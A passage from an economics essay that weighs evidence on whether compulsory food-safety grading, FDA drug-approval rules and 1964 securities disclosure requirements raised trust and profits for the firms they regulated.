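Carlos Arnade, Linda Calvin and Fred Kuchler, economists at the US agriculture department, estimated in 2009 that retail spending on bagged spinach fell by about 20 percent over the 68 weeks after the warning. Spending on leafy greens as a whole fell by only about 1 percent, because shoppers switched to other salads. Farms that grew only spinach were therefore hurt more by the loss of trust, and had much more to gain from a common standard, than farms that also grew lettuce.

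The FDA had written to California's growers in 2005 about 19 outbreaks linked to leafy greens over the previous decade, which voluntary guidance had not stopped. After the spinach outbreak, the growers' trade association designed an agreement that took effect in 2007 under state law. Companies that pack and ship the greens choose whether to sign, but those that do may buy only from farms that follow the agreement's rules on matters such as water testing and distance from cattle. Government auditors check the farms. Companies handling about 99 percent of California's leafy greens joined.

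The spinach agreement lasted because companies that stayed out lost customers. Canada refused California greens from nonmembers, and large retailers made similar demands. That pressure was missing in the earlier example of ten firms with one reputation, where a voluntary pact collapsed because outsiders enjoyed the benefit without paying. The growers also had a political reason to sign, since state legislators were proposing compulsory rules that the industry liked less.

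In a University of California survey of growers, Shermain Hardesty and Yoko Kusunose found that food-safety costs per acre more than doubled in the agreement's first year, and that small farms paid more per acre than large ones. The agreement has not ended the outbreaks. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the Yuma area of Arizona and California, where growers had similar agreements, infected 210 people, five of whom died. That November the FDA told Americans to throw out all their romaine. Nobody knows how many outbreaks the agreement has prevented, so its value to growers is very hard to estimate.

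### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants offer a better test of whether safety information increases sales, because a local government can start publishing it on a known date. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results.

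In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change using inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital records. Hygiene scores rose after the cards appeared. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. These figures suggest that people spent more on eating out overall, as the lemons account predicts when buyers can tell good products from bad. Scores also rose in cities within the county that were slow to make the cards compulsory, where restaurants could choose whether to post their grades. Good restaurants therefore had some reason to reveal their grades without a law requiring it, although many may have expected one soon.

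Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent, but this result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. The same method also showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. This criticism does not affect the revenue figures, so restaurants may have earned more without their customers becoming any safer.

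The gain also depends on the grades staying informative. When New York City adopted letter grades in 2010, the restaurants' trade association opposed them, partly because it thought inspections were too inconsistent to sum up in a letter. An earlier study by Ho, which covered New York and several other places, found that a New York restaurant's score was a poor guide to its next one. In San Diego, almost every restaurant had an A, so the grades gave customers little help in choosing between them.

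## Did drug approval rules help drug makers?

People who take a medicine often cannot tell whether it worked. Most colds go away by themselves, and a pill that prevents heart attacks feels the same as one that does nothing. Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe, and until 1962 without showing that it worked. Congress added each requirement after a disaster. Drug makers opposed parts of both laws, and their industry later became one of the most profitable in the country.

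### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The 1906 law did not forbid the sale of a deadly medicine. The FDA could seize this one only because the label called it an elixir, which meant it should have contained alcohol.

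Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to file evidence that a new drug was safe for its intended use. It could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. Medicine makers had fought an earlier and broader bill since 1933, chiefly because it would have given the FDA power over their advertising. Congress left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator the companies preferred. Congress added the safety requirement only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, and it met much less resistance.

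The 1962 law began as an effort to lower drug prices. In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on companies that patented minor variants of existing drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Kefauver wanted companies to prove their claims and to license patented drugs to competitors after three years. The companies fought hardest against the licensing plan. The American Medical Association opposed requiring proof of efficacy because it thought practising doctors should judge which drugs worked.

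Kefauver's bill was stalling when The Washington Post reported in July 1962 that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October, without the licensing plan. Companies now had to prove that a drug did what they claimed for it. The amendments also abolished the deadline for the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over tests on people.

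The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, so the episode was a weak argument for requiring proof that drugs work. It was a better argument for supervising experiments, because thalidomide's American distributor had given the drug to doctors to try on patients. The drug makers failed to stop the new testing requirements but kept the patents their profits depended on.

### Fighting over the older drugs

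The FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels of experts, who reviewed about 3,400 products. The panels rejected Panalba, Upjohn's profitable combination of two antibiotics. Upjohn sued to keep it on sale and lost in a federal appeals court in 1970.

The industry's trade association sued over the FDA's demand for controlled trials, which compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't. It won at first because the agency had skipped public consultation, but lost after the FDA reissued the rule properly. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's power to withdraw a drug without a hearing when its maker had no such trials to offer. By 1984 the FDA had found more than 1,000 of the reviewed products ineffective.

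These lawsuits are weak evidence that the rule hurt the industry as a whole. The companies that sued stood to lose products, and some were like the sellers of bad goods in a lemons market. The review also removed some competitors of the companies whose drugs passed.

### Approval as a service to drug makers

The strongest argument that approval helps the industry comes from Katz (2007). *Pharmaceutical Lemons* argues that medicines are especially prone to the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, because even a patient who has used a drug can't judge it. Effects vary from person to person, so only a trial with many patients can show whether a drug works, and most doctors can't run one. Without a trusted certificate such as approval, companies have little reason to develop good drugs.

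Katz finds most private remedies weak for medicines. Customers can stop buying a headache pill that doesn't work, but repeat purchases don't reveal a danger that takes ten years to appear. Guarantees work only if a court can tell that the product failed. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company of London promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its device. A customer named Carlill caught it, sued and won. For most drugs, however, a court couldn't tell whether the medicine had failed or the patient had been unlucky.

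The usual complaint about approval is that it uses up a drug's patent. American patents last 20 years from filing, and Katz cites an estimate that approval comes on average eight years after the patent, which leaves about 12 years of protected sales. Suppose that without the approval rule a company could start selling after four years and have 16 protected years. Leaving aside the cost of the trials, approval would then pay if it raised yearly profit by more than a third. Katz accepts that it could not pay if it took 19 years.

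The comparison also depends on what companies would do without the rule. They might have to set up their own certifying body or spend more on advertising, so the net cost of regulation is only the difference between its cost and the cost of those alternatives. Katz notes that some companies try to gain an advantage over rivals by running more trials than the FDA requires, which suggests that some testing would happen anyway. Katz does not measure how much approval adds to what buyers will pay, and presents the article as an agenda for research.

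Buyers will pay more for an approved drug only if they trust the approver. Daniel Carpenter explains in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA won this trust by cultivating the groups it depended on, such as Congress, scientists and the public, and by showing competence when they were watching. In 1937 it tracked down most of the unsold Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked the thalidomide story to the Washington Post, and the FDA confirmed the details. Other countries later copied the agency's methods.

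Drug makers could rely on the FDA's definitions as well as this reputation. The agency defined the phases of clinical trials and what counted as evidence that a drug worked, so companies knew what they had to produce. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk magazine compares the result to a "smooth, if expensive, toll road". The process was less smooth at first. In 1982 Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, ran a trial without asking whether the FDA would accept its way of measuring success, and the FDA rejected the product. The agency now routinely meets with companies to settle such questions in advance.

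The industry's growth is consistent with these accounts, but also with the rules having had no effect. Antibiotics arrived in the same years as the 1938 law, and health insurance later paid for a large share of prescriptions. Katz admits that branding and regulation developed together, which makes it hard to say whether companies could have built trust without regulation. Telling the explanations apart requires comparing the industry's growth with that in a country that had no such rule, or with what companies would have done without it.

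The economist Sam Peltzman described one such test in a footnote more than thirty years before Katz wrote. If certification raised what buyers would pay for new drugs by more than it cost companies to comply, companies would have launched more new drugs after 1962.

### The fall in new drugs

Drug makers launched far fewer new drugs after 1962. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

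Peltzman then estimated how many they would have introduced without the law. In the model, companies want a certain number of formulas on the market, which depends on recent sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have:

*new drugs this year = k × (formulas wanted − formulas already available)*

Data from 1948 to 1962 gave a value for *k* of about 0.67, so a gap of 60 formulas would lead to about 40 new drugs a year. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and Peltzman counted the money patients saved by not buying them. But the loss from missing useful drugs was much larger than those savings, and the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on patients'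 spending on medicines.

The estimate uses only 15 years of data, and the model leaves out science and the cost of research, so anything else that changed after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. Drug introductions had already been falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model treats that earlier decline as a normal cycle. Katz cites the economic historian Peter Temin, who objected that the amendments took effect gradually and could not have caused the drop of the early 1960s.

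Other critics argued that the fall might be harmless or unrelated to the law. The FDA first replied that only minor drugs had disappeared. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, later argued that the discoveries of the 1950s had used up the easy research opportunities. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that after thalidomide, doctors and companies would have become more cautious about new drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Some scientists pointed out that safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive anyway.

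Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas examined these replies in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). If only minor drugs had vanished, new drugs as a group should have kept most of their sales. The table shows their figures, with combined sales calculated from the number of drugs and average sales per drug.

| Years of introduction | New drugs | Average yearly sales per drug | Combined yearly sales | Share of the prescription-drug market |
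|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | $1.7 million | $407 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | $2.7 million | $247 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | $3.2 million | $242 million | 5.5% |

The average new drug sold more after 1962, as Katz's argument would predict. But the same figures imply that the whole market more than doubled between 1961 and 1971, so sales per new drug grew more slowly than total drug sales. New drugs lost most of their market share to older ones.

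Peltzman had also checked the reply about minor drugs against the judgements of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association. Fewer than 10 percent of new chemical entities appeared ineffective, both before and after 1962. This seems to conflict with the Academy's review, which led the FDA to reject nearly a third of the older products. Part of the explanation may be that the review also covered combinations such as Panalba. Companies had been launching about 300 combinations and copies a year before 1962, and the law probably removed many worthless ones.

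Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effect from other causes. Thalidomide had been sold in Britain too, and British companies had access to the same science, but Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues measured research productivity, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, it fell almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that Schmidt and the other critics were partly right, since something other than American law was making new drugs harder to find. The larger American fall suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. In more careful estimates, Grabowski and colleagues found that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

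Britain is an imperfect control. The data include only two years before 1962, and Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. British companies also sold in the United States, so American rules could have reduced their productivity too, in which case the comparison understates the law's effect.

The decline did not last. Approvals averaged 18.5 a year in the 1980s and 27.4 in the 1990s, as companies adapted to the rules and advances in biology opened up new research. Danzon and Keuffel (2014) note in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* that the estimated cost of developing a drug still kept rising, from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s, with no major change in the explicit requirements. The 1962 law was one of several causes of expensive drugs. But for at least the law's first decade, the evidence is against the claim that certification encouraged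 innovation.

### Why the largest companies came out ahead

Fewer new drugs need not mean lower profits, because a company with popular older drugs benefits when rivals launch fewer new ones. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) separated the effects by company size, measured by research spending, and again used British productivity trends to control for influences other than American regulation. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only modestly, and they apparently gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from lower research productivity.

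Suppose a large company earns 90 a year from old drugs and 10 from new ones, while a small company earns 10 a year, all from new drugs. If the law halves earnings from new drugs and, by reducing competition, raises earnings from old ones by a tenth, the large company's income rises from 100 to 104 and the small company's falls from 10 to 5.

If approval had worked mainly by building trust, small companies should have gained the most, because doctors already knew the big manufacturers and a government certificate was worth more to a company they had never heard of. Katz suggests that regulation might help companies with few products compete, but leaves the question open. Thomas found instead that the largest companies gained because they had fewer competitors, which did not require any new customers to enter the market. This is good evidence that the law helped incumbents, but not that it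 helped the industry as a whole. Trust may still have brought some benefit that was smaller than the burden on small companies.

Large companies also got their drugs approved faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including ones the FDA had not approved. They found no consistent evidence that the advantage came from political influence, which they tested using measures such as lobbying budgets. Up to 70 percent of the advantage came from two other sources. The FDA was more certain about companies whose work it had seen many times, and big companies more often submitted the first drug for a disease, which patients pressed the FDA hardest to approve. Regulatory capture therefore does not seem to explain the pattern, but newcomers still wait longer for approval.

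The advantage of size weakened later. Danzon and Keuffel point to the thousands of small companies that entered the industry from the 1980s onwards, which suggests the barrier to entry was not impassable. A 1984 law also made it easier to sell generic drugs, the cheap copies that other manufacturers sell when a patent ends. Their makers only had to show that a copy was chemically equivalent and acted the same way in the body, instead of repeating the original trials. In return, the owners of the original drugs got up to five extra years of patent protection.

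Generics rose from 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 to 80 percent in 2011. Much of the rise came from state laws that let pharmacists substitute them and insurers that rewarded patients for accepting them. But patients would probably be less willing to take a generic from an unfamiliar manufacturer if no regulator had checked it. Generics are perhaps the best case for the trust effect in medicines, although the gain went to generic makers and patients at the expense of the companies that developed the drugs.

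### Paying for faster review

In 1992 drug makers accepted a law under which they pay the FDA to review their applications. Congress tied the money to hiring more reviewers and meeting deadlines. The FDA now aims to decide on a standard application in ten months and on an important new treatment in six. By 2010 the fees came to $573 million, or 62 percent of the cost of the review process. The fee for a full application was almost $2 million in 2013.

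According to government figures cited by Katz, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Some of the gain was temporary, since the time for standard drugs with wholly new ingredients rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20. Still, a company whose drug makes $200 million a year earns about $217 million more if it starts selling 13 months sooner. It would have received part of that money later anyway, because the 1984 law already extended patents to make up for time in review. Even so, the gain is much larger than a $2 million fee.

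The companies' willingness to pay shows how much they value speed. It is weaker evidence that they value certification, because approval was already compulsory, and even a company that thought the process worthless would have paid to get through it faster.

The fees also put at risk the FDA's reputation, on which Katz's argument depends, because drug makers were now paying their regulator. The FDA was slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a best-selling painkiller, caused heart attacks, and critics partly blamed the fees. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006.

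Spending on medicines grew rapidly even as public trust in the FDA fell, which suggests that public trust did not drive demand. Doctors choose most prescription drugs and insurers pay for them, so professional opinion may matter more than public opinion. Danzon and Keuffel conclude that the fees drug makers pay the FDA did more good than harm, because patients got drugs sooner and the additional safety problems appear to have been small compared with that benefit.

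### The FDA loses its staff

The Trump administration's overhaul of the FDA provides a rough test of the reverse case, a weaker regulator. *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics* (Beasley, Reuters, July 2026) reported that the agency had lost more than 3,000 employees since early 2025, including heads of important divisions. If FDA approval is valuable to drug makers, they should defend the agency when it weakens, and their share prices should fall.

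Many drug makers defended the FDA. An open letter against its first job cuts in 2025 drew around 500 signatures from executives, investors, patient advocates and others, according to BioSpace's *FDA Reels From Indiscriminate Job Cuts Under Trump*. In *A Letter to Senate HELP Committee Chairman Bill Cassidy*, sent that April, 207 biotechnology leaders and investors said they relied on the FDA's "guidance and rigor" and asked Congress to restore its core functions. In May 2026 more than 100 biotechnology leaders warned of a "crisis of confidence" and urged the president to appoint Richard Pazdur, who had regulated cancer drugs at the FDA for decades, as commissioner, according to BioSpace's *Biotech Leaders Pitch Pazdur as Next FDA Chief*.

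These protests support Katz less than they seem to. The government cut the FDA's staff but kept the approval requirement, so companies needed the same permission from fewer people. Even a company that would prefer no approval rule would object to that. The signatories complained of missed deadlines, delayed meetings and changing decisions as well as lost expertise.

Small companies had the most to fear, although Thomas had found that they lost the most from the rules. *Trump health policy uncertainty sends biotech sector into deeper slump*, a Reuters report in The News International, described the firings as especially risky for small and medium-sized companies with treatments in trials but nothing on sale. Such a company depends on investors' money and may run out while it waits for a decision. A large company with approved drugs can wait, and may even benefit if its competitors are delayed.

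Share prices also fell, for mixed reasons. On Friday 28 March 2025, news broke that Peter Marks, head of the FDA's division for vaccines and gene therapies, had been pushed out.

Moderna's shares dropped 12.8 percent on the Monday morning after the ouster of the FDA's top vaccine regulator, and a fund that tracks biotechnology companies dropped 2.8 percent, according to Reuters' *Pharma Stocks Sink After Ouster of Top FDA Vaccine Regulator*. BioCentury's *XBI tumbles as ‘Wall of Worry’ takes hold of biotech* (2025) reports that the main biotechnology fund fell 7 percent over two days while the wider market barely moved.

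President Trump then announced large tariffs, and stocks fell. The fund ended the week down 10 percent and the market down 8 percent. If biotechnology shares usually move by 1.25 percent for every 1 percent move in the market, the abnormal return for the week was zero. The two-day figure is a better measure because it predates the tariffs, but it also reflects a fear specific to vaccine makers, since the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was a long-standing critic of vaccines and Marks had defended them.

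The same fund fell sharply again in May 2025, when the FDA chose Vinay Prasad to succeed Marks. Prasad had criticised the agency for approving some drugs on weak evidence, and BioCentury's *Prasad’s hiring as head of CBER rattles biotech investors* (2025) describes investors considering whether approval would become harder. In Carpenter's theory a stricter regulator can increase confidence in everything it approves, but investors expected stricter approval to cost companies money. They may have been thinking of the drugs already in trials under the old standard, whose makers would pay more long before they benefited from any increase in trust. The two falls suggest that investors wanted a regulator who was predictable and inclined to approve drugs.

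The industry was also in trouble before this. Gulf Today's *Dozens of biotech firms face funding barriers* (2025) reported that a biotechnology index was at less than half its 2021 peak in April 2025. Nearly 30 percent of the smaller listed companies were worth no more than the cash they held.

The disruption continued through 2026. Prasad left in April and the commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. In November the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That month the agency quietly shelved Makary's disputed scheme for very fast reviews, and the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner. As of 1 December, some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of the president's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

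Patients and doctors have had less reason to react than investors. By July 2026 the FDA had kept up its pace of approvals, and it had approved nearly all the medicines in pharmacies before the cuts. If buyers become warier, they will probably hesitate first over drugs approved since the cuts, and companies will see slower sales of new products some years from now.

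## Did compulsory disclosure help companies whose shares were traded?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, which depend on managers most buyers never meet. Like buyers of used cars or medicines, these investors cannot easily judge the quality of what they are buying, so disclosure could raise the price of honest companies' shares. This gain is easier to measure than the gains in food and drugs because markets quote share prices every day.

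### What Congress required in the 1930s

The US federal government did little to regulate share trading before the crash of 1929. Congress then passed two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 covered new issues. A company selling shares or bonds to the public had to register them with the government and give buyers detailed information, including its accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covered shares that people were already trading, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, divide the duties of traded companies into four:

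- Registration: three years of balance sheets and profit statements, plus the names and pay of directors and officers.
- Regular reports: annual and half-yearly reports, and notice of important events as they happen.
- Proxy statements: information sent to shareholders before they vote, such as the qualifications of board candidates and what executives earn.
- Insider reports: the shareholdings and trades of officers, directors and large shareholders. A company could also reclaim any profit that an insider made by buying and selling its shares within six months.

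Companies listed on a stock exchange had to register, file reports, and send proxy statements and insider reports. Many other companies traded over the counter, through dealers. They never had to send proxy statements or insider reports, and they had to register and report only if they had sold a substantial issue since 1936.

The New York Stock Exchange fought the 1934 bill. Its president, Richard Whitney, argued that the exchange could police itself and urged brokers and listed companies to protest to Congress. Much of the dispute was over limits on trading and on buying shares with borrowed money, and the exchange won concessions there. Congress let the Federal Reserve set the borrowing limits instead of writing them into the law, and it gave enforcement to a new commission instead of the Federal Trade Commission, but it kept the disclosure requirements. Whitney went to prison for embezzlement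 in 1938, which weakened his case for self-policing.

In 1933 the New York Stock Exchange began to require independent audits from companies that applied for a listing. A fair test of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore compares the market under the Act with one in which the leading exchange was already tightening its rules, at least for the companies that chose to list there.

Share trading shifted away from the exchanges between 1935 and 1961. Ferrell (2003), in *Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns*, reports that over-the-counter share sales rose from $2.1 billion to $38.9 billion over that period, or from 16 percent of exchange sales to 61 percent. Exchange sales grew about fivefold. The shift is only weak evidence that the law failed to make listed shares more trustworthy, because managers choose where a company's shares trade, and investors who want a particular company have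 to follow. Many people at the time believed that companies stayed off the exchanges to avoid disclosure.

### Thirty years of argument

George Stigler published the first test of the Securities Act of 1933 in 1964. He compared new shares sold in 1923–28 with those sold in 1949–55. Buyers earned about the same average return in both periods, and Stigler concluded that the law had not helped them. But the variance of returns, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, had fallen by about half.

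Defenders of the law thought the narrower spread of returns was the benefit. Suppose one new share returns 60 percent and another loses 40 percent, for an average return of 10 percent. If better information leads investors to price both shares more accurately, the first might return 30 percent and the second lose 10 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the worst loss falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

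In 1973, the accounting scholar George Benston examined the 1934 law by comparing 314 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales figures before the law with 193 that had not. If compulsory disclosure mattered, the shares of the 193 should have behaved differently once the law forced those companies to publish. Benston found almost no difference between the two groups' shares, either before or after the law.

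Critics replied that the two groups were too similar for the comparison to show much. Many of the 193 had already published their profits and balance sheets and left out only their sales. The law also made companies in both groups liable for false statements. If the threat of lawsuits made accounts believable, Benston's method would have missed that effect.

Carol Simon reexamined new issues in 1989 and confirmed that returns were less dispersed after the 1933 act, apparently because investors' forecasts had become more accurate. But she also found that dispersion across the whole market fell by 45 percent during the Great Depression, so the law may explain little of the change. Every study of the 1930s laws has this problem, because the laws were passed during the worst slump in American history and applied to all listed companies at once. Chow (1983) found that the 1933 act reduced shareholder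 value, but the sample was small.

The statistical dispute reflected a disagreement about whether investors and companies can arrange disclosure by contract. Stigler's side held that they can, and that a company withholds information only when it is expensive to produce, useless to investors or valuable to competitors, so forcing it out does harm. The other side said such contracts are hard to enforce. A shareholder who sues pays the costs while every other shareholder shares the benefit, so most wait for someone else to act. A regulator does not have this problem and may be better at spotting fraud than a judge who rarely sees a securities case.

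The legal scholar Paul Mahoney agreed with Stigler and went further. In *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997), he argued that stock exchanges should write the rules for the companies they list, since an exchange that wants investors' business has good reason to write sensible ones. In *The Political Economy of the Securities Act of 1933* (2001), he argued that the 1933 act had protected established investment banks by slowing the sale of new issues, which hampered newer firms that competed by selling quickly and directly to the public. On this account, the act benefited part of the industry by raising rivals' costs rather than by building trust.

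### The gap that Congress closed in 1964

In 1963 the SEC published a study of the markets that included a survey of over-the-counter companies. About a quarter of them sent shareholders no financial information. When these companies asked shareholders to elect directors, 73 percent of the requests left out the candidates' names and 95 percent did not report what managers earned. The study also found that 93 percent of the fraud cases the SEC had recently reported involved companies outside the 1934 law's disclosure rules.

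Many of these companies were large enough to list on an exchange. Greenstone and colleagues found market values for 1,033 of them, and 532 of those were worth more than the smallest quarter of listed companies.

The Senate passed a bill in July 1963 to extend all four duties to larger over-the-counter companies. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers lobbied against it, arguing that compliance would be expensive and that business should be free of such burdens. Edwin Etherington, the president of the American Stock Exchange, told Congress that most companies would pay only $1,500 to $3,000 a year. His exchange stood to benefit from the bill because it was losing potential listings to the over-the-counter market, which had looser rules, but Congress apparently believed his estimate. The House spent months on the size threshold and on whether to exempt banks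 and insurers, and President Johnson signed the law in August 1964. It covered companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold fell to 500 two years later.

Listed companies had already obeyed these rules for thirty years, so they gave economists the control group that the 1930s had lacked.

### What the share prices showed

Greenstone and colleagues collected weekly prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies, mostly from printed issues of *Barron's*, a financial newspaper. They grouped the companies by size and by how much they already disclosed at the start of 1963. They compared the groups with 1,915 listed companies, matching on market value and on the ratio of accounting value to market value.

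| Over-the-counter companies | Number | Disclosure duties before and after | Return above Treasury bills, January 1963 to November 1965 | Estimated gain compared with matched listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, not yet reporting | 240 | 0, then 4 | 55.9% | 11.5% to 22.1% |
| Large, already reporting | 738 | 2, then 4 | 43.8% | 1.9% to 8.4%, not significant |
| Small, not yet reporting | 124 | 0, then 0 | 38.0% | negative, very imprecise |
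| Small, already reporting | 94 | 2, then 2 | 31.7% | negative, very imprecise |

Gains were largest at the companies that had to change the most. The estimated gain for the 240 newly covered companies was $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. The median one was worth $9.1 million in 1963, so its shareholders gained roughly $1 million to $2 million. By Etherington's estimate, it would have paid at most $3,000 a year for the required disclosure.

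Most of the rise came while Congress was debating the bill, but share prices also rose when each company complied. Over the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement of a company's filing, its shares earned an abnormal return of about 3.5 percent, with no unusual movement in the weeks before or after. Other market news is unlikely to explain this because the announcement dates varied with the end of each company's financial year.

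The economists also checked their method on the period from November 1965 to the end of 1966, when investors learned almost nothing new about the law, so it should have found no effect. None of the 32 estimates for those months was distinguishable from zero, so over-the-counter shares were not simply doing better than listed ones throughout the decade.

The newly covered companies also grew faster. From 1962 to 1966 their profits, measured against their initial market value, rose 35 to 44 percent more than those of listed companies. Their average sales growth was 84 to 109 percentage points higher, though a few very fast growers accounted for most of that difference. The typical difference was 9 to 17 points.

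### How far to trust the result

Before any statistical adjustment, the newly covered companies beat their matched listed companies by only 7.8 percentage points over almost three years, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate of 11.5 to 22.1 percent appears only after standard adjustments for how each group's shares respond to the general market and to differences in returns between small and large companies, cheap and expensive shares, and recent winners and losers.

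The other results depend less on the adjustments. In the raw figures, the newly covered companies still did better than large over-the-counter companies that already reported, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in fifty. The gains around compliance dates also hold up without adjustment.

Part of the 3.5 percent gain when companies complied may reflect what investors learned about their plans rather than the value of the disclosures. Companies could avoid the rules by shrinking or by reducing their number of shareholders, so news that one had filed may also have reassured investors that it was healthy and had little to hide. Companies that already published accounts gained the same 3.5 percent when they complied, although they had only two new duties and showed no clear gain over the whole period.

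The growth figures are even harder to interpret, because they start in 1962, two years before the law passed. Greenstone and colleagues take them as a sign that disclosure made managers work harder for shareholders. But if these companies were already growing quickly for other reasons, that growth would also have raised their share prices.

It is also unclear what investors valued in the new rules. Moody's, a commercial publisher, already printed accounts for nearly all the newly covered companies. Yet the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was about one percentage point wider for these companies' shares than for those of similar companies that filed with the SEC. One likely reason is that investors could not rely on the published accounts, because state courts usually did not let them sue an accountant for carelessness unless they had dealt with the accountant directly. This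 supports the critics of Benston who thought that liability mattered more than publication.

Finally, the result applies to companies that had avoided disclosure, often by giving up a listing or a new share issue. Their insiders may have had more to hide than most, in which case an average company would gain less from the same rule.

### Why managers fought a law that raised their share price

Shareholders may have gained at managers' expense. Greenstone and colleagues rely on a model by Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Wolfenzon, in which the people who control a company can divert some of its money to themselves. Diversion covers excessive pay, pointless acquisitions that make a manager more important, and trading on private information. Private contracts cannot impose penalties heavy enough to stop diversion. Disclosure makes diversion easier to detect, which reduces it and raises the share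 price.

Suppose a chief executive owns 20 percent of a company and spends 10 units of its money on a lavish office that he or she values at 4. If a disclosure law ends the spending, the chief executive's shares rise by 2, but losing the office leaves him or her worse off by 2 overall. Outside shareholders gain 8, so the law produces a net gain of 6. Only a chief executive who owned more than 40 percent of the company would support it.

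If the chief executive had taken the 10 in cash, ending the practice would transfer 10 to shareholders and create no new value. Share prices would rise by the same amount in both cases. Greenstone and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of billions as an upper limit on society's gain, and say they cannot tell how much of it came from insiders.

This explains why trade associations run by managers would oppose a law that their members' shareholders liked. It does not show that the lobbyists acted for that reason, since nobody can observe diversion directly, and some managers may have sincerely overestimated the law's cost.

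The model also implies that a founder who has yet to sell shares should welcome the law. Investors expect some diversion and pay less for the shares, so a law that makes diversion harder lets the founder sell at a better price. Resistance should come from people who sold their shares at a discount long ago and have enjoyed the benefits of control since. In food and medicine, new rules mostly burdened newcomers. Here established managers have the most to lose, though newcomers still have to pay for the accounts.

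Shareholders could in principle have collected the gain without a law by forcing a company to list on an exchange. But some companies were too small to list, and insiders may have owned a majority of others. In the rest, an activist would have paid for the whole campaign and received a fraction of the benefit. Once the law made disclosure compulsory, companies had less reason to avoid the exchanges, and 30 of the 215 newly covered companies still in the sample when it passed moved to one between 1963 and 1966.

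The law does not seem to have driven many companies out of business. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) report in a shorter version of the study that 77.5 percent of the newly covered companies were still in the sample at the end of 1966, compared with 81.2 percent of listed companies of similar size.

### A second study of the same law

Allen Ferrell, a legal scholar at Harvard, independently studied the 1964 law, focusing on share price volatility. He followed about 760 over-the-counter companies from 1962 to the start of 1968 and calculated the variance of each company's monthly returns after removing movements common to the market and to each industry. The average variance fell from 140 before the law took effect to 90 afterwards, while among listed companies it rose from 33 to 91.

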